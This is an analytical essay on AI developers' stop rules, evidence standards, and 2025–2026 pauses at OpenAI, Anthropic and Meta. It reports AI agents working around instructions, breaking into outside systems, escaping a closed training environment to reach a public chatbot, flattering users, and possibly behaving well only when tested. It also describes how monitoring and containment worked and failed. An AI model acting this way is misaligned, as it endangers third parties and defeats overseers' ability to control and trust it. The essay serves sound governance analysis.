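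Few rules restrict internal use, and those that do apply mainly to "large-scale" use. Google DeepMind requires an approved safety case before large-scale internal deployment of a model that could greatly speed up AI research. For models that could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, it requires one only before external deployment. OpenAI requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches its High level for cybersecurity. Neither company gives a number for "large-scale". Use by a dozen engineers with a powerful agent and permission to change the company's code might not count, although it could do a great deal of damage.

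The rules also differ in what they require after release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy could oblige the company to withdraw a model. OpenAI promises less. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will validate the information and "review the sufficiency" of the safeguards, but the model can stay in use during the review.

OpenAI's Critical rule is the clearest promise to stop training, but its restart condition is unusually easy to meet. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. Taken literally, this wording would let OpenAI resume training once it had written a standard for them, even if it had not yet met that standard. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which suggests that OpenAI intended to do more than write a standard.

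In August, after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, OpenAI paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements. This is consistent with the rule if those requirements counted as the missing Critical standard, but hard to reconcile with it if "halt further development" means stopping all work on the model.

The Critical rule for self-improvement might also take effect late. One of its two triggers is a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. If that means three months, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before this trigger applied. The other trigger, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could come sooner, but OpenAI gives no way to measure it.

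OpenAI's most precise stop rule is the August rule, which is outside the framework and gives staff 30 minutes to show that a critical security alert is false. It resembles the nuclear rule more closely than anything else the company has published because it starts from a specific event, sets a deadline and makes stopping the default. But OpenAI only aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so an agent could run for about an hour before anyone has to stop it. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the announcement who may waive the pause or what evidence would end it.

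OpenAI has since made it easier to carry out such an order. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a system called Control Room can stop further model output in a research task within 35 seconds of receiving a command, though somebody still has to decide to give that command. OpenAI built the system into the computers that run the models, so it works even if the researchers running a task haven't provided their own way to stop it.

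### "Crossed" and "cannot rule out"

The forty-volunteer study shows how much the standard of evidence matters. The volunteers with the model passed 55% of the time and those without it 25%, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the invented company had set its threshold at 40 points, the measured difference would be below it. But with only twenty people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 54 points, so it could also be above the threshold.

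When evidence is inconclusive, a rule that requires proof that a model has crossed a threshold would let the company continue, while a rule that applies whenever the company cannot rule out a crossing would require it to act. Under the second rule, anyone who wanted to go ahead would need to produce better evidence.

That evidence requires a larger study as a model approaches the threshold. If the true difference were zero, a study of about this size would usually be enough to rule out a difference of 40 points. If the true difference were 30 points, the company would need about 340 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out 40. At 35 points, it would need roughly four times as many. A company under this standard will therefore usually have to add safeguards before its model is actually dangerous, and some of the resulting restrictions will be unnecessary.

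The two standards diverge further when safe and dangerous models get much the same score on a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a case. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws and had experts assess Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

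On 7 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra did. If OpenAI had required proof before treating Astra as Critical, it would have classified the model as High for those 25 days. Under the more cautious standard, OpenAI put stronger security in place while it was still building the tests that determined whether Astra met the Critical level.

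But OpenAI has not clearly written this standard into its stop rules. The Preparedness Framework leaves the decision to a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when "unable to rule out" that they had, and attributes this to "an abundance of caution". This describes past practice, so OpenAI could act differently next time without breaking the rule.

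Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was firmer, requiring the company to be confident that a model was far enough below the threshold and to show that researchers with realistic resources couldn't get dangerously useful results from it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. The European Union's code of practice also puts the burden on the company. Signatories may proceed with development, release or use only if they have determined that the severe risks are acceptable, though they make that determination themselves.

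A "cannot rule out" rule stops distinguishing between models once tests can't exclude danger in any new one, because every new model then triggers it. The decision then depends on the safeguards, and at that stage the company can return to a more lenient standard. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards as a whole, which also include filters, monitoring and access limits, sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, two days after OpenAI had placed it at the highest level of danger in its framework.

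The release may well have been justified, but outsiders can't check it against a fixed standard because the framework requires a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard without publishing any figures. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected in 2025 that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection became more serious once OpenAI had a Critical model to release. OpenAI's November proposal would rightly require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each shared threshold, but this requirement will mean little until someone defines "sufficient".

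### What clinical trials teach about repeated tests

A company tests a model many times during training, and the more tests it runs, the more likely it is that at least one will give a misleading result by chance. Medical researchers have long had a way to handle this problem. In a large trial, an independent committee reviews the results while patients are still receiving treatment, because it would be wrong to keep giving people one treatment if the other is clearly better. But the committee can't stop the trial just because the difference looks significant once, since that result may be due to chance.

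The usual statistical test accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated what happens when researchers apply it again and again as results come in. With five equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. O'Brien and Fleming (1979), in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials*, proposed boundaries that bring the total back to 5%. The committee demands overwhelming evidence early on, when it has few results, and relaxes its demands as the trial proceeds:

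| Look | Chance of a false alarm so far, using the usual 5% test each time | O'Brien–Fleming: stop only if chance alone would produce such a result less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 13% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14% | 4.1% |

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial used boundaries of this kind. Researchers gave 3,837 people who had survived a heart attack either the drug propranolol or a placebo, and the trial's committee planned to review the results seven times. At the sixth review, in October 1981, the test statistic for deaths was 2.82, well beyond the boundary of 2.23. The committee recommended stopping, and the trial ended nine months early. That decision was much easier to defend because the researchers had chosen the boundary before they knew the results.

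An AI company shouldn't use these numbers as thresholds for its danger alarms. O'Brien and Fleming wanted to avoid declaring a treatment better too soon. If a company demanded equally strong evidence before pausing a training run, it would ignore almost every early warning. A false alarm might delay training by a few days, while a missed warning could be far worse. Trial committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

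The correction is more useful when a company keeps testing a model until it passes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the company runs up to five independent tests and releases the model after the first pass, the model has a 41% chance of being released. To keep that chance at 10%, each test would have to be strict enough that a dangerous model passes only about 2% of the time. The company could also decide in advance how many attempts to allow, and combine the results from all of them instead of counting only the latest.

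This can happen even when everyone is honest. A team sees a bad score, finds a plausible fault in the test, fixes it and tries again. The fix may be reasonable. But teams rarely look as hard for faults in a test that their model has passed, so the remaining errors tend to make models look safer than they are. Requiring teams to run every repaired test on earlier models that passed would catch some of these errors.

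Statistical boundaries don't solve the problem when the company changes the model between attempts. In a trial, the drug stays the same throughout, but after a failed test, a developer usually trains the model further. That training may have removed the danger or may only have taught the model to do well on that test, so the company needs questions that the training team has never seen. Boundaries also correct only for chance. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, repeating the test will make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

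Fixing the tests in advance also has a drawback, because fixed tests can miss new risks. Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024 partly for this reason. Drug trial researchers register their main measurement before they begin, which stops them from picking the most favorable one later, but they rarely face this problem to the same extent. A company could keep a small set of fixed tests for its stop rule and add new ones freely, as long as the new tests could trigger a halt but not cancel one.

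AI companies could perhaps copy the committee more easily than the mathematics. Its members have no stake in the drug, and they usually see the interim results while the sponsor doesn't, so the sponsor can't time its decisions to suit the results. The committee normally only recommends, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does, and the sponsor decides. But a sponsor needs a strong justification to overrule outside experts on a boundary it agreed to beforehand. OpenAI's advisers, by contrast, are insiders, and the company has published no boundary for them to apply.

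## Can a company keep its promise to stop while its competitors go on?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its rule that it would halt a model's training or deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It had concluded that no developer should promise in advance to stop alone, because the others would carry on and the world might end up in more danger. The company had not reached the point where the rule would have required a pause.

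### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic built its early policies on if-then commitments. If a model reached a given level of ability, the company had to have matching safeguards in place, and it would hold the model back until they were. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels".

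Anthropic's promise to stop always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of its policy. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote. GovAI thinks many people took the promise as binding anyway, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

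Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for every developer:

| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its existing protections, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
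| Helping expert teams make new types of weapon | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | The same argument, but for well-funded attackers |
| Sabotage by a model that people rely on heavily | Report on the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating large-scale research | Security projects, fuller monitoring, alignment tests and outside review | Protection against state-backed thieves and against insiders, including the chief executive |

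Anthropic once required itself to take some of the measures in the last column. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were lax. It now begins with weaker requirements and tightens them if competitors are strict or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the requirements are therefore lower than they would have been under the old approach.

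Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND had judged protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

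The old rule also gave the people assessing Anthropic's models an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. Dropping those consequences removes the incentive, but it also means that much less would happen if the assessors honestly reported that a model had crossed the threshold.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

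In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes promises that depend on its competitors:

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
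| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that it could match it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

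The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines by their ability to do research. Anthropic's models qualify if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also qualify if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. The promises would not require Anthropic to delay because of a model that could help build a biological weapon but met neither condition.

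Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build highly capable models, and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it isn't alone in the lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures. This situation is probably more likely than either of the two that would require Anthropic to delay, and it is one where many people would most want a stop rule.

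Anthropic also needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before any of the promises applies. It concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its best judgement. Anthropic could have written a "cannot rule out" rule here too, for example by treating itself as the leader until it had evidence that a competitor was close.

On 2 April 2026 Anthropic added that the appendix doesn't prevent it from holding models back in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic called the April revision mostly clarification, which seems right, since a company can always be more careful than its policy requires. The addition sets no condition that outsiders could hold the company to. Anthropic delayed its next model voluntarily in November.

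### Exceptions at other companies

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a clause for the same problem. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

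These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, which could apply before the competitor had passed a threshold. The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders can see whether it happened. Staying ahead of the worst developer is a weak requirement. If a careless competitor's filter stops 50% of attacks, OpenAI could let its own filter fall from 95% to 60% and still be more protective. OpenAI would also have to judge that this didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

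Google DeepMind's exception is vaguer. In version 2.0 of its framework (February 2025), it said that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It didn't specify how many others would have to do so, or promise to announce a change.

Meta may not need a separate clause, because its rule for stopping development covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already enables the same catastrophe, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enables it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology instead compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release doesn't change the threshold.

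### Does stopping alone make the world safer?

Anthropic's case against unilateral promises is a collective-action argument, meaning that what is best for everyone may be a bad choice for anyone who does it alone. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The risk to the world depends on every developer, so a company that stops removes only its own share.
2. Its competitors carry on, and those with the weakest protections set the pace.
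3. The company that stopped falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence others.
4. The total risk may therefore rise, so no company should bind itself in advance to stop whatever the others do.

Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The numbers in this example are invented. A careful company adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and its competitor adds 6. Each earns 13 units of profit if both go on. A company that goes on alone earns 20, and one that stops earns nothing. Both companies count each percentage point of total risk as a loss of 2 units.

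| What happens | Total risk | Careful company's payoff | Competitor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go on | 8% | 13 − 16 = −3 | 13 − 16 = −3 |
| The careful company stops; the competitor continues as before | 6% | 0 − 12 = −12 | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| The careful company stops; the competitor speeds up | 9% | 0 − 18 = −18 | 20 − 18 = 2 |
| Only the competitor stops | 2% | 20 − 4 = 16 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Both stop | 0% | 0 | 0 |

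Stopping alone lowers the total risk if the competitor's risk rises by less than the 2 points that the careful company removes. The competitor's risk might rise because it gains the careful company's customers and staff and speeds up, or because it can no longer use that company's safety research. A company that adds little risk removes little by stopping, so even a small rise in competitors' risk can cancel the benefit. The argument against stopping alone is therefore stronger for careful companies than for reckless ones, though reckless companies can also make it.

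A second problem is that, with these payoffs, each company does better by going on whatever the other does, although both would prefer to stop together. The careful company loses by stopping even when that would cut the total risk by a quarter, so it has a motive to believe that its competitor would speed up. Anthropic's policy gives no estimate of how strongly competitors would react.

A pause could also make competitors more careful. GovAI thinks one would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have spurred others to act. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, thinks that in the current political climate a company that stopped alone would look deluded and alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He may be right about 2026, but his forecast depends on a political climate that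 one serious accident could change.

The length of the pause matters at least as much. A competitor can't gain much from a two-week pause, but it could take over most of a company's business during one that lasts years. Anthropic's argument is strong against a promise to stop until the company solves a problem that may take a decade, but it gives almost no reason to keep a model running while engineers repair a broken filter. OpenAI's August rule on security alerts makes no exception for competitors' actions.

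### The critics and the replies

Many people had relied on Anthropic's promise. Some critics say that employees repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that people made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky wishes the original policy had not sounded so much like a unilateral commitment, but says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. A voluntary pause was never one of his main aims. He wanted these policies to push companies to build safeguards sooner and to give regulators tested practices to copy. That may be what he intended, but the public had only Anthropic's wording to go on, which was easy to read as a promise to stop.

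Critics also argue that a company hasn't bound itself if it can rewrite the rule whenever it likes, and the timing supports them. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He considered the change urgent because he saw no plausible way to meet the requirements by then except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would set the company back, and Anthropic changed this one before it first faced that situation.

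Announcing the change early was still better than finding an exception just before a release. A company that wanted its promises to last could make them slower to weaken, for instance by giving six months' notice before relaxing any of them. Anthropic only requires itself to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

A further objection is that a company can justify continuing by arguing that its marginal risk is small. Suppose ten companies each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave nine-tenths of the danger, and all ten go on. Anthropic makes this argument harder to use by requiring a public comparison with competitors and sometimes approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it sets no limit on how much risk the argument can justify. A fixed limit on the company's own risk,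 whatever its competitors do, would at least prevent it from using their growing risk to justify more of its own.

GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but it came round to cautious approval. It saw three options for Anthropic:

- keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind
- keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt the company to claim that it was adding little risk
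- drop the promise and explain why

GovAI preferred the last of these, partly because it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. It still expects the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since admitting to high risk in a Risk Report will cause less outcry than breaking a promise. It also worries that other companies will copy the retreat but not the Risk Reports and Roadmap that came with it.

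These options leave out promises that a company could keep without its competitors doing the same. GovAI suggests some, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level of capability. It also argues that if only collective action will work, as Anthropic says, then Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances and has written a private document about them, but he has very low confidence that anyone could turn them into a reliable public rule. This is a reasonable worry about a rule meant to last for years. Without a public rule, though, outsiders would have no way to know whether those circumstances had arrived.

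### Proposals for stopping together

Nine months after the change, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed rules for the whole industry. On 22 November, Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text. He called for "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026).

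Pachocki thinks the matter is urgent because abilities have appeared without warning as perplexity fell. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the logarithm of perplexity was below 0.8. After upgrading to a model at about 0.76, OpenAI began getting answers to long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027 and that monitoring is unlikely to improve as fast. Before going past the first limit, developers might need a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and further limits would follow.

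With a shared number, companies would know where their competitors were supposed to stop, but they would also need to know whether those competitors had stopped. Citing Reuters, IBTimes Australia reports that the proposal doesn't settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Infocom, a Greek publication drawing on TechCrunch, adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures.

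In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a METR employee who is not sure perplexity is exactly right for pacing, but thinks it is much better than counting computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called the measure an excellent research tool but warned that using it as the basis for a limit has drawbacks that a complete system would need to mitigate. In this small example of cooperation, each company gave its competitors commercially useful information, though OpenAI had to publish first without knowing whether anyone would follow.

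Writing for OpenAI on 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed shared thresholds and called for evolving limits on how far AI surpasses people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether developers can monitor their models. They also complained that they have to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They didn't explain who would enforce the limits, or commit OpenAI to stopping at the first threshold if its competitors refused to stop.

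A few hours earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a law. Mathur describes the proposed law's five principles in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI improving itself, and measures to control the pace of development. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. No company could train or deploy a model beyond specified capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

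Amodei argued that voluntary promises aren't enough, because one company that ignores the standards could endanger the public even if most others follow them. The payoff example supports his argument. Both companies are better off if they stop together, but the competitor could then gain up to 8 units by going on alone, and the careful company 16. The careful company is more tempted because it adds less risk. An agreement to stop would hold only if each company stood to lose more than it gained by breaking it.

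The most specific part of the proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model for research aimed at improving future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Work on security, alignment and safety will be exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use.

A rough calculation shows why Anthropic might accept 14 days alone but want a law for 90. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 180 days, and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast as the model before it. A company that waits still makes progress with its old model, so it loses only the extra speed:

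| Waiting period | Delay for each new model, compared with a competitor that doesn't wait |
|---|---|
| 14 days | About 5 days |
| 60 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 30 days |

Mathur says leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days each time could lose a three-month lead after three models, while waiting 14 days each time would delay it by about two weeks over the same period. The delay would be longer if new models sped up research more, which is also when a wait would be most useful.

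A legal waiting period would need careful definitions. A company could release a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and claim that none was "significantly" more capable. It could also label research as safety work when that research also makes models more capable.

An American law might not bind developers in China, whose models Mathur estimates are six to twelve months behind. Under the assumptions above, a 90-day wait before each release would use up a six-month lead after six models, or about three years. That leaves American companies some room to slow down without an international agreement, but less if Chinese developers are catching up for other reasons.

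## When companies did stop, what made them?

Anthropic's 14-day wait is voluntary, as were most earlier stops. In at least eleven known cases during 2025 and 2026, developers halted training, withdrew models or held back releases. In a twelfth case, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and released it. In the table, "none cited" means public accounts of the decision mention no written rule behind it.

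| Case | What the company found | Who decided | What halted, and for how long | Did a written rule require it? | What permitted a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model flattered its users | Nobody named | The update, withdrawn within days of release | No | OpenAI went back to the earlier version |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It might help novices make biological weapons | The chief executive and the RSO, under the policy | Nothing; Anthropic added safeguards | Yes | Not needed |
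| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Nothing yet; OpenAI wanted more tests | Sam Altman announced it | Release, for about three and a half weeks | No | The tests put the model below the High level |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026 | It worked around its instructions during internal use | Nobody named | Internal use, for an unknown time | None cited | New safeguards |
| OpenAI's research computers, July 2026 | Agents had broken into Hugging Face | Nobody named | Work in which models could run code or reach the internet | None cited | A more secure setup, then approval job by job |
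| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | The same break-in, and early evidence about Astra | Nobody named | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | None cited | Stronger security, wider monitoring and smaller trial runs |
| Astra, from 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities | Nobody named | Internal work that fell short of new security standards | Probably | Moving each job to a secured environment |
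| OpenAI's training, 20 September 2026 | An agent got out of a closed training environment | Nobody named | One run for good; most other work with the strongest models, for 11 days | Almost certainly for the one run; none cited for the rest | A repaired gap and further attempts to break the system |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour | Nobody named | Public release, still on hold in mid-November | None cited | Nothing yet |
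| Anthropic's cyber evaluations, summer 2026 | Models had broken into three organisations during tests | Nobody named | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments, for several weeks | None cited | Unknown |
| Meta's Muse, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Mark Zuckerberg disclosed it | Release, for an unknown time | None cited | Unknown |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident, according to the company | Dario Amodei announced it | General release of new frontier models; the next model's pre-training, for at least six weeks | No | Better detection of misuse; enough progress on safety by January |

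The third column is the least informative because OpenAI usually says "we" when it announces such decisions. Outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a pause, whether Altman had to be persuaded, or who would have been accountable for continuing.

### Acting before anything went wrong

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 followed its written rules most closely. The company's evaluators found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete quotes Jared Kaplan, then Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, as telling TIME that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. It also determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection.

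In this case a finding led to a decision much as the policy's designers had intended, without a disaster first. But Anthropic had the required safeguards ready, so following the rule didn't stop the launch. A harder test of such a rule would be a model that needs safeguards the company doesn't have. Anthropic hadn't faced that case by February 2026, when it dropped its promise to halt.

OpenAI's delay two months later was also a precaution. On 11 July 2025, Altman announced that the company needed more time for safety tests before publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, a step it couldn't reverse. OpenAI's researchers trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the High level, and OpenAI released the model on 5 August. The Preparedness Framework required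 OpenAI to assess the model but let the company decide how much testing was enough.

### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI withdrew another model after its own staff had started to use it. The model could work alone for long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. According to OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (July 2026), the model sometimes got around its instructions and restrictions to finish a task, so OpenAI took it offline to build new safeguards. One employee, who posts as roon, said that the system was well loved and that withdrawing it slowed the company's own work.

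OpenAI's rule on large-scale internal use did not prevent this. Either the rule didn't apply to the model, or OpenAI wrongly judged its first safeguards sufficient. Mowshowitz praises the withdrawal and the candid report, but he argues that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it patches each visible fault and leaves the underlying tendency alone.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model during the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Constantin, Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Capability thresholds give little protection against this error, because a company that thinks a model is weak has no reason to apply the rules for strong ones.

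OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from working on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later opened a more limited and secure route, and staff assessed each job before it resumed. Then it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

OpenAI's stop was more selective. After testing Astra, it found on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security reported that some of Astra's training and evaluations already met the stricter security standards and could continue, but a significant number of jobs had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to upgraded environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which is sensible because pausing safety research delays the work that would justify ending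 the pause.

The break-in and the Astra finding came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI had a written rule for models at the Critical level, which explains the restrictions on Astra. The two-week pause covered the latest models meant for release, whether or not they had reached that level, so the break-in is the more likely cause of the pause.

On 18 August, OpenAI said that before restarting its largest run, it would train and test on a smaller scale to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The announcement didn't say what results would be good enough to restart, so someone at OpenAI had to decide, and outsiders can't compare that decision with a standard set beforehand.

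### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent got past OpenAI's containment. It was supposed to search for information in a stored copy of the web, with no live connection. When the searches failed, it found a way to reach a public chatbot and asked for help with its task. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

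OpenAI stopped the run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Its reason, quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, was that the safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did detect the model's access that day, but the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* adds that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them.

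The safety case was useful here even though it was wrong. OpenAI had written down the assumptions behind its confidence, so when one failed, it could see that other runs relied on it too. Without that record, it would have been easier to treat the event as one agent's misbehaviour and stop only that agent's run.

OpenAI would end the pause only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further red-teaming, in which testers try to break the system. The red-teaming matters more, because closing a known gap does little to show that there isn't another. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved and to start a new run instead. India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions, pauses training* (2026) reports that the training process had correctly penalised the model's behaviour, so OpenAI could have argued that the problem was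 already correcting itself.

Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider. IT之家 reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The incident happened 11 days before 1 October, so that figure may include the time between stopping the first run and deciding to stop the others.

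By 18 November, OpenAI was describing training without live internet access as the responsible approach for its frontier models, given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security. It also has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape its containment. This is a broader change than the restart conditions required.

### From an alert to a halt

The September run should have stopped sooner under OpenAI's August rule on security alerts. The rule covered training with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost certainly included the September run.

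| Step | OpenAI's rule | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Within 30 minutes of the first sign of concern, as a target | After about 15 minutes |
| Decide | Pause unless staff can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false | A reviewer began work three minutes after the alert, but the run continued |
| Halt the model | No published limit in August; within 35 seconds of an order since November | Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert |

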